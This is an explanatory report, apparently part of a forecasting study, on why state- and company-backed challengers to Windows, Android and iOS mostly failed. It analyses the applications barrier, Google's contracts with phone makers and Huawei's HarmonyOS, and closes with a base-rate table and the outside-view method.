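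Aurora OS is the equivalent for phones and tablets. It was developed from Finland's Sailfish, and Rostelecom took control of its developer in 2018. The Russian developers have continued on their own since the Finnish company broke off business with Russia, so Aurora meets the requirement for the adaptation grade. Its users are officials, postal workers and employees of other state enterprises. In one of the largest deployments, census takers carried about 360,000 Aurora tablets in 2021. Russians own well over 100 million smartphones, so even if all those tablets had been phones in daily use, Aurora's share would have been under 0.5 per cent.

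Private companies were slower than the state to replace foreign software. Microsoft, Oracle and SAP, the German maker of business software, suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022, but software already installed kept working. Banks, manufacturers and energy companies continued to run Windows on desktops, Oracle databases behind their websites and SAP systems for accounts and stock, often without official updates or with help from local contractors. In 2024 Microsoft began to cut Russian organisations off from its cloud products, which run on Microsoft's own servers, so those customers could not keep using an old copy.

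A Russian factory running an unsupported copy of Windows is at the "operation" grade of the four, and any newly discovered security hole stays open unless someone finds a workaround. Many firms evidently preferred this to replacing the software, even though the supplier had left and the state was pressing them to switch.

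## Recording the outcomes: companies that challenged Windows, Android and iOS

Unlike a government, a company that launches an operating system cannot order civil servants to use it. It has to persuade buyers, developers and usually device makers. Seven companies tried between 1987 and 2015, and few people now choose any of their systems for a phone or an ordinary PC. Shares in the table are of worldwide sales unless otherwise noted.

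| System | Base | Money spent or written off | Applications against the leader's | Peak share | Years | Position in 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS/2, IBM | Own code, begun with Microsoft | Tens of millions of dollars on developers and on copying Windows functions | 2,500 against 70,000 | 10% of PCs with Intel-type chips | 1987–2006 | Withdrawn | Adaptation, until 2006 |
| Windows Phone, Microsoft | Own code | $7.5 billion written off | 300,000 against about 1.4 million | 3.3% | 2010–2017 | Withdrawn | Adaptation, until 2017 |
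| Tizen, Samsung | Linux | Unknown | Unknown | Under 1% of phones | 2015–2017 on phones | On Samsung televisions | Adaptation on phones, rival on televisions |
| Firefox OS, Mozilla | Linux and the Firefox browser engine | Unknown | Unknown | Under 1% | 2013–2016 | Continued by another firm as KaiOS | Adaptation, until 2016 |
| Fire OS, Amazon | Android | $170 million, mostly on the Fire Phone | 293,000 against 1.43 million | Negligible on phones | 2014–2015 on phones | On some Amazon devices | Adaptation |
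| YunOS, Alibaba | Linux and Android's app software | Unknown | Unknown | About 14% of phones sold in China in 2016, by analysts' estimates | 2011–2017 on phones | Renamed AliOS, used in cars | Adaptation, until 2017 |
| Sailfish, Jolla | Linux, from an abandoned Nokia system | Unknown | Runs many Android apps | Under 1% | 2013 onwards | On sale in small numbers | Adaptation |

Companies mostly publish the cost of an operating system when they write it off, so the large sums in the table come from failures. Samsung never announced a charge for Tizen, and its cost is not public.

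"Adaptation" is an odd label for OS/2 and Windows Phone, since their makers wrote them. They get that grade because the "own product" grade requires at least 10% of the home market for two years, and there is no evidence that either held that share for that long. OS/2 reached 10% only at its peak. YunOS exceeded 10% in China for one year, according to an estimate.

### Too few applications

IBM and Microsoft released OS/2 together in 1987 but fell out a few years later, when Windows began to sell well. IBM continued alone and released a much improved version, OS/2 Warp, in late 1994. According to Judge Jackson's 1999 findings of fact in the Microsoft case, in the part that the U.S. Department of Justice published as *The Applications Barrier to Entry* (2006), IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers and to copy some of the functions that Windows programs call. At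 its peak OS/2 ran about 2,500 applications, while Windows ran more than 70,000. In 1996 IBM stopped asking developers to write for OS/2.

Jackson traced the applications barrier to costs. Writing a program is expensive and copying it is nearly free, so developers adapt a program to a smaller system only if the extra sales cover the cost of doing so. Many would write for a new system if they knew others would too, but each waits for someone else to take the risk first. The system's owner can't pay them all, because that would cost far more than the system could earn.

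He also described why new systems often begin well and then stall. The only photo editor on a new system gets every customer who wants one, so a few developers come early to avoid competition. Once each popular category has a program, developers no longer have that reason to come, and the system is left with thousands of applications and a small share of the market.

Windows Phone followed this course with far more money behind it. Its store grew from 100,000 apps in June 2012 to 300,000 two years later (The Next Web, 2014), but its share of smartphone sales hardly moved. The market research firm IDC (2014) put it at 2.4 per cent in 2012 and 3.3 per cent in 2013, and Gartner (2015) put it at 2.8 per cent in 2014. The store still lacked many of the apps users cared about. Digital Trends reported in mid-2014 that only six of the 25 most popular free iPhone apps were available on Windows Phone.

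In April 2014 Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business, which made most Windows Phones, for $7.2 billion (Fortune, 2015). Fifteen months later it announced that it would write off about $7.6 billion, more than it had paid, and cut up to 7,800 jobs. In October 2017 Joe Belfiore, a senior Windows executive, confirmed that Microsoft had stopped developing new features for its phones. He said it had paid developers and even written their apps for them, but the "volume of users is too low for most companies to invest" (Meyer, 2017).

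The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, was an early critic of the barrier and disputed both Jackson's reasoning and his figure of 70,000 programs. That figure is a poor yardstick, since nobody uses 70,000 programs. OS/2 reached a tenth of its market with less than 4 per cent as many applications as Windows, while Windows Phone got about 3 per cent of its market with roughly a fifth as many as Google's store. A forecaster should therefore ignore the size of a catalogue and check whether it includes the 25 or 50 most popular programs, and whether they get updates at the same time as on rival systems.

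A harder objection is that a weak product also ends up with few users and few applications, so finding the two together proves little about which caused which. Windows Phone had faults of its own. In 2012, for example, Microsoft released a version that existing phones could not run. The evidence on OS/2 is better because it comes from IBM's private planning. In 1995, while IBM still hoped that OS/2 could rival Windows, it calculated that its own PC business would lose 70 to 90 per cent of its sales volume if it didn't install Windows 95.

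Amazon's Fire Phone is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests that a phone fails without Google's apps. It went on sale in July 2014 with Fire OS, Amazon's altered version of Android. By the end of August Amazon may have sold only 35,000, according to an outside estimate repeated by VentureBeat (2014). That autumn it still had $83 million worth of the phones in stock, although it had cut the price to 99 cents with a two-year contract (Seetharaman, *Amazon Reports $170 Million Writedown Due to Unsold 'Fire' Phones*). Amazon's app store was growing fast and ended 2014 with about 293,000 apps to Google's 1.43 million (The Christian Science Monitor, *Sorry, Apple. Google Play store now has more apps than iTunes*, 2015). But the phone was also expensive at launch and tied to a single American network, AT&T. An Amazon executive blamed the price (Mangalindan, *Amazon exec*, 2014). The missing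 Google apps can't have helped, but the phone had so many other problems that they may not have decided the outcome.

A challenger can try to get around the barrier by making its system run the old system's programs. Jackson thought this practically impossible with Windows, because Microsoft kept adding functions faster than anyone could copy them. OS/2 did run many programs written for older versions of Windows, which gave developers less reason to write OS/2 versions. Jolla, a Finnish company that former Nokia engineers founded in 2011, faced the same problem on phones. Its Sailfish system runs many Android apps through a compatibility layer, so its users have plenty of software, but a developer who has already written an Android app gains almost nothing by writing one for Sailfish. Jolla also has no control over how Google changes Android.

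### Google's contracts with phone makers

Google publishes Android's source code, and anybody can alter it to make a separate system, which engineers call a fork. The free code covers only the basic functions of a phone. The Play Store, Google Search and Google's other apps are separate, and a phone maker needs a contract with Google to install them. In the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018), which announced a fine of €4.34 billion, the Commission objected to three sets of terms in these contracts:

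- A maker that wanted the Play Store also had to install Google Search and Google's browser, Chrome.
- Some large makers and mobile networks received a share of Google's advertising revenue, provided that they installed no rival search service on an agreed range of devices.
- A maker that installed Google's apps on any of its devices could not sell "even a single" device running a fork that Google had not approved.

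The third was the one that blocked rival operating systems. A maker with forty models might have tried a fork on one of them at little risk, but under Google's terms it could have lost the Play Store on the other thirty-nine. More than 90 per cent of apps downloaded to Android devices came from that store. Outside China, Google also had over 95 per cent of the market for phone operating systems that other companies could license, so makers had almost no alternative.

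Amazon ran into these terms when it looked for companies to build Fire OS devices. Six of the largest phone makers refused, telling Amazon that an agreement would clearly breach their contracts with Google. Google argued that Fire OS failed for several reasons, including its lack of the Play Store, as the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026). The EU's lower court, the General Court, accepted that there could be other reasons but pointed out that they were not independent of Google's commercial policy, since Google had deliberately kept the Play Store for makers that accepted its terms. Google was also adding functions to its private software that the free code lacked, and apps that relied on those functions worked badly on a fork.

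In September 2012, a dispute over a phone for China showed the public how the contracts worked. Acer, a Taiwanese computer maker, was about to launch a smartphone with YunOS, an operating system that Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, then called Aliyun. The Next Web's *Alibaba* (2012) describes Acer as the system's best-regarded partner so far, after what Alibaba said were three years of development. Acer cancelled the launch on the day. Android Central's *Acer forced to halt device launch over Android compliance* reports that journalists were already on their flights. Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, reported in *Acer-Aliyun Phone Launch Delayed After Google Pressure (Updated)* that Google had threatened to cancel Acer's Android licence for its other phones, and that 90 per cent of Acer's phones ran Android.

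Google did not deny that it had objected. It said that members of the Open Handset Alliance, its association of Android companies, had promised not to ship incompatible versions of Android, and that Aliyun was an incompatible version. Alibaba replied that Aliyun was a different system that merely ran some Android apps. Andy Rubin, who ran Android, said that Aliyun used the Android software that runs apps, and that Acer could work with Alibaba if it left the alliance. Google's Play Store did not operate in China, so Google's leverage came from the phones that Acer sold elsewhere.

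YunOS then grew among Chinese phone makers that sold mainly at home and had less to fear from Google, including Meizu, in which Alibaba invested $590 million in 2015. Through them it reached its estimated 14 per cent of Chinese sales, making it the most successful of the seven in a home phone market. It never had a comparable position abroad, and within a couple of years Alibaba had shifted its focus to cars and household devices.

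Samsung met the same obstacle in 2013 with its first smartwatch, which ran an altered version of Android. South Korea's competition regulator, which fined Google 207 billion won in 2021, found that Google had called the watch a breach of contract. It also found that Samsung moved its watches to Tizen and lost about 70 apps that outside developers had made for the first version.

The European case ended eight years after the Commission's decision. In 2022 the General Court struck out the part about shared advertising revenue and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. It upheld the rest, including the part about Google's ban on forks. Google argued that it needed the ban so that apps would work on every Android phone. The judges replied that the Commission had never objected to such rules for phones with Google's apps, only to Google's control over the same manufacturer's other phones. Google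 also said the ban protected its reputation, but the judges thought it could have done that by refusing to let forks use the names Google and Android. *Google Android* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union dated 2 July 2026, reports that the court dismissed Google's final appeal, so the fine stands.

The judges ruled that the Commission did not need to determine what would have happened without the contracts to prove its case. The judgment therefore establishes that the ban hindered forks, but not that Fire OS would otherwise have succeeded. Events since 2018 suggest that the contracts were only part of the problem. That October Google changed its terms in Europe to let phone makers sell forks alongside ordinary Android phones, but in the eight years since, no large maker has built up a fork there. Habit or fear of losing Google's goodwill in other markets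 may be part of the reason, but the makers' main difficulty is probably that European buyers still expect the Play Store. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI services (*Alphabet specification proceedings*, 2026).

### Arriving late

Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and the first Android phone followed in 2008. Windows Phone arrived in late 2010. The first phones with Firefox OS went on sale in July 2013, Jolla's that November, the Fire Phone in July 2014 and Samsung's first Tizen phone in January 2015. Android and iOS together already had about 94 per cent of smartphone sales in 2013. According to IDC (2015), they had 96.3 per cent by the last quarter of 2014, Windows Phone and BlackBerry had most of the rest, and all other systems accounted for 1.8 million of the 377.5 million phones sold.

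Arriving late hurts a challenger mainly because the leaders keep gaining applications while it is still developing its system. Jackson made this point about Microsoft, which never had to attract developers to Windows in a market that a single competitor already dominated. An entrant in the 1990s did, so it had to spend more than Microsoft ever had. Android was also late, but only by about a year, and Google offered it for free when phone makers badly needed an answer to the iPhone. Being early does not guarantee success either, as OS/2 failed despite going on sale three years before the version of Windows that became a hit.

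Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, tried to catch up by designing Firefox OS so that apps were built like web pages, which meant that in principle anything on the web could become an app. It aimed at people in poorer countries who were buying their first smartphone. But popular services did not automatically offer apps, and WhatsApp, which many of those buyers wanted most, never released an official version. Android phones also kept getting cheaper, and Mozilla gave up on phones at the end of 2015.

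What happened after Firefox OS failed is better evidence about developers than the failure itself. KaiOS Technologies adapted the Firefox OS code for phones with number keys, and the Indian network Reliance Jio sold such phones very cheaply to its customers. WhatsApp released a version for them in 2018, after Jio had used the low price and its own network to sign up some 25 million users.

Samsung could have done something similar on a much larger scale, since it was selling around 300 million smartphones a year, but it did not put Tizen on its main models. It dropped a planned Russian launch in 2014, saying it needed more time to build up the applications, and then sold a few cheap Tizen phones, mostly in India. Samsung presumably made the same calculation that IBM had made for its PCs in 1995. A manufacturer large enough to give a new system millions of users earns its money from the dominant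 one and stands to lose a great deal if its customers object. Huawei, whose HarmonyOS is the main exception among phone systems, had already lost Google's services when it took the risk.

### Where the challengers survived

Several of the seven found a smaller market that needed fewer applications. IBM kept selling OS/2 to companies, mainly banks, that ran particular programs on it, and charged them about two and a half times the price of Windows 98. Jackson noted that a small system can survive and even make a profit despite the barrier, but cannot draw many people away from the leader. His example was BeOS, which had about 750,000 users and 1,000 applications and was usually installed alongside Windows on the same PC. Enthusiasts still use Sailfish, and Russia's Aurora OS was developed from it.

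Tizen did best. Samsung has used it on its smart televisions since 2015, and a television needs only a few dozen popular applications, most of them for watching video. Samsung is the world's largest television maker, with between a sixth and a fifth of all sets sold, so no streaming service can ignore it. Buyers get Tizen with the television they choose, which makes them somewhat like the captive users of a government system, although they can buy another brand next time. Samsung decides what goes into the next version and writes it, and Tizen has held well over a tenth of the television market at home and abroad for years. Taken literally, the scale therefore rates Tizen a rival on televisions. On phones, its original target, it never got past adaptation.

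Fire OS has a lower grade even where it sold well, because it is an adaptation of Android. Google writes each new version and Amazon then alters it. In its better years Amazon made about a tenth of the world's tablets, helped by very low prices, and its television sticks were also popular. Amazon never needed other manufacturers' consent for its own devices, and the ban on forks did not apply to it because it had no contract with Google to lose.

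Amazon is now replacing Fire OS. In October 2026 it announced a line of Alexa Tablets, starting at $229, that will run Android with Google's store, according to *Amazon unveils Alexa Tablets running Android with Google Play* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon's own announcement, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026), advertises access to millions of apps. *The new Alexa Tablets prove it's time for Amazon to make another Android phone* (Boxall, 2026) suggests that the company may have learned from its earlier mistakes.

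Amazon has moved further from Google on televisions. Its new system for Fire TV, Vega OS, is based on Linux and is not a version of Android (*Getting started with Vega OS development*, 2026). Android Authority reports that Vega, unlike Fire OS, does not let users install Android apps from outside Amazon's store. Amazon has said that it will keep Fire OS alongside Vega (*Amazon confirms it is not giving up on Android for Fire TV*, 2025). Vega could earn the own product grade on televisions if enough of Amazon's customers move to it. On the new tablets, where customers expect far more apps, Amazon has gone back to the operation grade at best, because it depends on Google for both the app store and the operating system.

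## The strongest success on record: Huawei's HarmonyOS

HarmonyOS is the operating system of Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. No other phone system launched since Android has taken a lasting share of a large market from Google and Apple. In November 2026 Huawei announced that more than 100 million phones, tablets and PCs ran versions of HarmonyOS that contain no Android code. Governments that want their own AI stacks are likely to cite HarmonyOS as proof that they can build them, so the forecast depends partly on how much of its success another country could repeat.

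### From the American blacklist to the break with Android

Huawei had prepared for a cut-off from foreign technology long before one came. *Engineering ecological analysis of rise of Huawei's HarmonyOS and its implications* (Wang, Lyu and Fu, 2025) traces the project to the end of 2010. By then, several of Huawei's attempts to buy foreign companies had failed, and it drew up an "escape plan" to develop its own versions of seven basic technologies, including chips, operating systems and databases. In 2016 it approved work on its own kernel. The paper is a friendly account by Chinese academics who visited Huawei and interviewed its staff, but it is frank about disagreements inside the company.

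In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 70 affiliates on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying the listed organisations without a licence. Google then withdrew its services from new Huawei phones, which could still use Android's open code but not the Play Store or Google's own apps. Chinese buyers hardly noticed, because they were not using them anyway, but buyers elsewhere did. Huawei shipped 240 million phones in 2019, second only to Samsung, according to Cui (2024) in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. ABI Research's *Huawei’s HarmonyOS NEXT Platform Needs to Develop Its Value Proposition* puts its worldwide phone sales at 22 million in 2023, about a tenth of the 2019 figure, though American controls on chips and Huawei's sale of its cheaper Honor brand in 2020 explain a good part of the fall.

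Huawei unveiled HarmonyOS in August 2019, first for televisions, and put it on phones in June 2021. The phone versions still contained Android's open-source code and ran Android apps. Critics called the system repackaged Android, and they were right in terms of the four grades, since it was an adaptation like Amazon's Fire OS.

Huawei's managers argued for a long time about whether to go further, and decided only in early 2022 to replace Android's Linux kernel with their own and give up compatibility with Android apps. The resulting system, HarmonyOS 5, came out in October 2024 under the name HarmonyOS NEXT. It also has its own programming language.

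Even then, Huawei shipped the Mate 70, its most important phone that winter, with HarmonyOS 4.3, which still ran Android apps. The new system lacked too many apps (Lu, in *From Mate70 to HarmonyOS NEXT*). Huawei switched new phones to it in 2025. According to Li (2025), in *Devices Running on Huawei's HarmonyOS 5 Top 20 Million*, the new system took ten months to reach its first 10 million devices and two more to reach 20 million.

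| Date | Devices on HarmonyOS 5 or later | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 20 million | Huawei |
| December 2025 | 27 million | Huawei |
| End of March 2026 | 55 million (smartphones only) | Industry ministry |
| June 2026 | 66 million | Huawei |
| August 2026 | 80 million (HarmonyOS 6 only) | Huawei |
| September 2026 | 90 million (HarmonyOS 6 and 7 only) | Huawei |
| 24 November 2026 | 100 million | Huawei |
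| 2 December 2026 | 103 million | Huawei |

The device count doubled between December and March. Huawei sells roughly 12 million phones a quarter in China, so more than half of the new devices must have been phones that people already owned and updated. Gizchina's *HarmonyOS Hits 100 Million, but the Next Goal Is Harder* (2026) guesses that most of the first 100 million came from loyal Huawei customers upgrading. Mozilla had no existing phone owners to update when it launched Firefox OS.

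### How Huawei won the applications

Huawei got past the applications barrier mostly by building up a large number of users before telling developers that Android compatibility would end. For its first three years on phones, HarmonyOS ran Android apps, so developers had as little reason to write for it as they had for OS/2 or Sailfish. By the last quarter of 2023, when it still ran Android apps, it had 16 per cent of Chinese smartphone sales. A bank or food delivery company without a native app risked losing those customers when they updated to the new system. Jolla, with well under 1 per cent of any market, could not have put the same pressure on developers.

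Fortune (2024) reported that at the start of that year, nine months before the break, Chinese companies including McDonald's China and the owner of the payment service Alipay were rushing to build HarmonyOS versions of their apps and hiring people to do it.

Huawei also chose a target it could reach, the roughly 5,000 apps that by its own count took up 99 per cent of the time its Chinese users spent on their phones. According to ABI Research, Eric Xu, then deputy chairman, announced in April 2024 that more than 4,000 of them had moved over. But Wang and colleagues found just over 1,500 in Huawei's store that June, with the rest in development, so the April figure probably included apps that developers had only promised or begun. WeChat, which few people in China can do without, was not ready when the new system launched in October. It was still in internal testing in November, which helps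 to explain the Mate 70's older software.

Huawei also paid developers, though how much is hard to establish. Wang and colleagues describe a plan, begun in August 2023, to spend 10 billion yuan over three years on partners who build for HarmonyOS. Cui reported more than 6 billion yuan a year for developers, and ABI Research reported a fund of 7 billion. These figures are announced plans, and they may overlap. Money can't fully explain HarmonyOS's success, since Microsoft also paid developers and Windows Phone still failed.

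Huawei's practical help was more unusual. It gave app makers ready-made code and screen designs, assigned engineers to individual companies, and offered them advertising space on its phones' opening screens. It also worked to train programmers. Zhao Xiaogang, who had taught iPhone programming at Wuhan University for more than ten years, started China's first HarmonyOS course in 2021 after a Huawei researcher emailed him. To attract students, he let them drop the course at any point and take the final exam on an iPhone system instead. Enrollment grew from 30 in the first year to 120 by 2024, when more than 300 universities and colleges offered such courses.

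In December 2026 Huawei honored the 61,987 employees and 9,356 contractors who had worked on the system, and put the total investment at more than 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion (LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Honors Over 70,000 Internal and Partner Employees* (2026), which carries the company's press release). That is about $150 for every device now running the new system, and twice what Microsoft wrote off on Nokia.

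Huawei avoided the obstacle Alibaba had met when Google put pressure on Acer, because it made its own phones and designed their main chips. Google had also already withdrawn its services, so it had no licence left to revoke. Huawei could put the new system on every phone it sold in China without another company's permission.

The state also gave app makers reasons to support the system. Wang and colleagues report that the industry ministry classed HarmonyOS as key national infrastructure and pushed government apps to move to it. By April 2025, more than 3,000 public bodies and companies had begun adapting their internal office software. In March 2024, Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters, planned for local companies to produce a tenth of all HarmonyOS apps by the end of that year, and wanted over 1,000 software firms to qualify as HarmonyOS developers. Consumers, unlike the officials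 who had to use government systems, remained free to buy an iPhone, and in the last quarter of 2025 more of them bought iPhones than HarmonyOS phones.

### Huawei's figures and everybody else's

Almost every device count in the table comes from Huawei, which has been careful about what its figures measure. One question in its December press release was whether the 100 million devices announced in November meant total shipments, devices in service or devices active each month. Huawei answered only that the figure included smartphones, tablets and PCs. Most of the devices are probably still in use because the system is just two years old, but if the figure counts shipments, fewer than 100 million may be in use.

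There is little outside confirmation. On 16 November, eight days before the announcement, the tracker Qimiao Toolbox estimated that the new system had passed 100 million installations. TechNode's *Huawei’s native HarmonyOS tops 100 million installations, third-party tracker estimates* (2026) explains that the tracker uses data from AppGallery, Huawei's own app store, so it isn't an independent check. The Star's *Huawei’s HarmonyOS on more than 55m phones* reports that the figure of 55 million phones came from a vice-minister of industry, whose ministry promotes the system. A forecaster should also ignore larger totals, such as the 700 million devices Huawei claimed in 2023 or the 1.48 billion connected devices it claims now. The older figure predates the break with Android, and the newer one covers connected gadgets, which are counted separately from phones, tablets and PCs.

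Counterpoint, a market research firm, offers a better check, because it estimates sales across all brands. Counterpoint Research gives these shares of smartphone sales:

| Quarter | HarmonyOS, China | iOS, China | Android, China | HarmonyOS, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 17% | 14% | 69% | 4% |
| Q4 2024 | 19% | 17% | 64% | 4% |
| Q1 2025 | 19% | 14% | 67% | 5% |
| Q2 2025 | 17% | 16% | 66% | 4% |
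| Q3 2025 | 17% | 16% | 69% | 4% |
| Q4 2025 | 16% | 22% | 61% | 3% |
| Q1 2026 | 19% | 17% | 63% | 5% |
| Q2 2026 | 24% | 18% | 58% | 5% |
| Q3 2026 | 22% | 18% | 60% | 5% |

Second-hand reports of these figures are unreliable. Some reposts for the second quarter of 2026 swap HarmonyOS and iOS. *Huawei honors over 70,000 employees, partners* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Counterpoint as saying that HarmonyOS had a 19 per cent share and had led iOS for four straight quarters. Counterpoint's own table gives HarmonyOS 22 per cent for the latest quarter, and iOS was well ahead in one of those four. Counterpoint also revises its estimates by a point or two, so small changes mean little.

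HarmonyOS's share rose in 2026 partly because other companies' sales fell. A shortage of memory chips pushed up prices, and smartphone sales in China fell 10 per cent in the third quarter from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose 12 per cent. In a flat market, the same growth in Huawei's sales would have raised HarmonyOS's share from 17 per cent to about 19. Counterpoint thinks the shortage hurt Huawei less because it buys more of its parts from Chinese suppliers, and expects Huawei's own price rises in September to slow its growth.

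HarmonyOS has been above 10 per cent of Chinese sales in all nine quarters, but Counterpoint does not separate the new system from the Android-based versions that Huawei was still selling in late 2024 and early 2025. If the count starts when new phones switched over during 2025, the two years needed for the grade will end in 2027, and HarmonyOS would miss it only if sales fell by more than half. It therefore counts here as an own product, the only one of the phone systems covered so far to earn that grade without a law requiring manufacturers to install it.

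HarmonyOS looks less successful when measured by phones in use. Gizchina repeats an estimate by a blogger on the Chinese social network Weibo that China has about 1.28 billion active mobile users, so 100 million devices would be 7.8 per cent of that number. The share of phones is lower, because the 100 million includes tablets and PCs. At the autumn's pace of about 5 million devices a month, the new system would reach 10 per cent by the middle of 2027.

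### The "survival line"

In December 2025 Huawei announced that HarmonyOS 5 and 6 together had passed 27 million devices, which it called the "survival line". Gizmochina explains this as the smallest scale at which a platform can keep developers interested and keep growing. It is one of the few public estimates of how large a new operating system must be to survive the applications barrier, and Huawei had good reason to estimate it carefully.

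But the threshold is also convenient for Huawei, which announced it while crossing it. It is unclear how Huawei arrived at 27 million. Wang and colleagues use a different "life-and-death line" of 16 per cent of the home market, which HarmonyOS crossed in late 2023 while it still depended on Android apps. In December 2026 Huawei declared that 100 million devices had brought "critical mass" and a self-reinforcing cycle. It is too early to tell whether that is true. The three-year plan to fund partners was due to run out in 2026, and Huawei's claim will be much stronger if developers keep their HarmonyOS apps up to date as the payments shrink.

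### How many apps there are

Huawei claims more than 460,000 apps and services in its store. TechNode's *Huawei says HarmonyOS native apps top 100,000* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Xu put the number of native apps, meaning apps written for HarmonyOS, at over 100,000 and the number of apps available on HarmonyOS phones at over 400,000. Much of the difference is probably what Huawei calls atomic services, small programs that open without installation and often do a single job, such as showing a bus timetable.

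The smaller number is more useful because Huawei had set it as a goal. In November 2024 it regarded 100,000 apps as the mark of a mature system and hoped to reach that number within six to twelve months. It took twenty-one months. *Huawei Is Betting on the Future with HarmonyOS* (Sacks, 2026), an independent analysis, still put the total at about 30,000 in March 2026, the same number Huawei had announced the previous June. Either developers wrote about 70,000 apps in the next five months, or the March figure was out of date, or Huawei changed what it counts.

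Only about 17,000 of the 460,000 apps are available outside China, less than 4 per cent. *Huawei feiert großen Software-Meilenstein* (2026), an article on the German site mobiFlip, calls most of them mediocre and notes that Instagram is missing. Sacks doubts that people in Europe or the Middle East will buy a Huawei phone that can't run WhatsApp. The phones Huawei sells abroad still use EMUI, its older system based on Android, so the 5 per cent of world sales in Counterpoint's table consists entirely of phones sold in China. Huawei has signed up the ride-hailing company Grab and the airline Emirates as a start on foreign markets, and executives talk of expansion, but the company has not announced a date. Some American lawmakers want to stop the expansion. HarmonyOS is far from the rival grade.

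### What a middle power could not copy

Home market size comes first. If Huawei's survival line of 27 million devices is roughly right, a system with HarmonyOS's present 22 per cent share would need a country with more than 120 million phone users to reach it. India, Indonesia and Brazil have that many, and Russia and Japan might. In South Korea, with some 52 million people, 22 per cent would be about 11 million phones. The European Union has enough people, but its members would have to back one system together, and their citizens use different banks, railways and tax offices, each with its own app.

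Money is less of an obstacle than Huawei's total budget suggests. HarmonyOS cost about $15 billion over more than a decade, which France, Japan or South Korea could afford if they made it a high enough priority. Huawei spent 121 billion yuan, about $18 billion, on research and development across all its products in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026). That is five times the price of the whole Abu Dhabi cloud, and no government outside the two superpowers is likely to give one technology project anything similar. The larger budget also paid for the chips, the cameras and the phones that people wanted regardless of the operating system.

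Few middle powers have a company that sells phones on Huawei's scale. South Korea has Samsung, but Samsung had too much Android business to risk on Tizen. By contrast, the US government had already taken away most of Huawei's foreign business, so Huawei could abandon Android in China without losing much more. A government can subsidise a manufacturer, but it would hardly want its own national champion to lose most of its foreign business as Huawei did.

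Beijing's support is also hard to imitate because Chinese companies made most of the 5,000 apps that mattered, and they have strong reasons to cooperate with a project that Beijing favours. The foreign services that might have held out, such as WhatsApp and Google's apps, were already blocked in China. South Korea, with Kakao and Naver, and Russia, with VK and Yandex, have a similar advantage on a smaller scale. A German ministry would have to win over Meta for WhatsApp and Instagram, and Google for YouTube and Maps, while trying to replace Google's own operating system.

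## Turning the cases into base rates

A forecaster should count all sixteen attempts to replace a dominant operating system, eight by governments and eight by companies, because HarmonyOS alone would make a government too optimistic. The table leaves out Schleswig-Holstein, whose migration has barely begun. A plus sign marks a system still in use on phones or PCs.

| System | Sponsor | Home | Code | Captive demand | Cut-off | Sponsor makes devices | Peak home share | Years | Grade |
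|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRON | Matsushita, officials | Japan | Own | Planned | No | Yes | Almost none | 0 | None |
| WIPI | Government, industry | South Korea | Own layer | Every new phone | No | No | Nearly all new phones | 4 | Own product |
| Red Flag | Academy of Sciences | China | Adapted | Some ministries | No | No | Unknown | 14 | Adaptation |
| Kylin, UOS | Developers, state buyers | China | Adapted | Yes | No | No | Possibly near 10% | 25+ | Adaptation, perhaps own product |
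| LiMux | City of Munich | Germany | Adapted | Yes | No | No | Negligible | 14 | Adaptation |
| GendBuntu | Gendarmerie | France | Adapted | Yes | No | No | Negligible | 18+ | Adaptation |
| Astra Linux | Developer, state buyers | Russia | Adapted | Yes | 2022 | No | Unknown | 18+ | Adaptation, perhaps own product |
| Aurora OS | Rostelecom | Russia | Adapted | Yes | 2022 | No | Under 0.5% | 8+ | Adaptation |
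| OS/2 | IBM | US | Own | No | No | Yes | 10% (world) | 19 | Adaptation |
| Windows Phone | Microsoft | US | Own | No | No | From 2014 | 3.3% (world) | 7 | Adaptation |
| Tizen | Samsung | South Korea | Own, on Linux | No | No | Yes | Under 1% (world) | 2 on phones | Adaptation on phones |
| Firefox OS | Mozilla | US | Own, on Linux | No | No | No | Under 1% (world) | 3 | Adaptation |
| Fire OS | Amazon | US | Adapted | No | No | Yes | Negligible | 1 on phones | Adaptation |
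| YunOS | Alibaba | China | Adapted | No | No | No | About 14% | 6 | Adaptation |
| Sailfish | Jolla | Finland | Own, on Linux | No | No | Yes | Under 1% (world) | 13+ | Adaptation |
| HarmonyOS | Huawei | China | Own since 2024 | No | 2019 | Yes | 24% | 7+ | Own product |

Two of the sixteen cases, WIPI and HarmonyOS, reached the "own product" grade. None became a rival on phones or PCs. Tizen became one on televisions, but Samsung had built it for phones, so the count uses its result on phones.

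Peak home share is the weakest column, because five rows have only a worldwide figure. A worldwide figure can hide success at home, as it does for HarmonyOS. There is no sign that this happened in any of the five cases, but nobody seems to have published the home shares that would settle it.

### Why count past cases at all

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story Daniel Kahneman used to illustrate the planning fallacy. Kahneman's team was writing a new school curriculum in Israel, and its members' individual estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40 per cent had given up and that he could not think of one that had finished in under seven years. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took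 eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

The expert had known all this when he wrote his first estimate but had not thought of it as relevant. Kahneman and Tversky called a forecast based on a project's own plan the inside view, and a forecast based on a reference class the outside view.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the outside view into a procedure for planners. They choose a reference class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project. They then place the new project within that class, which usually means moving their first estimate towards the average.

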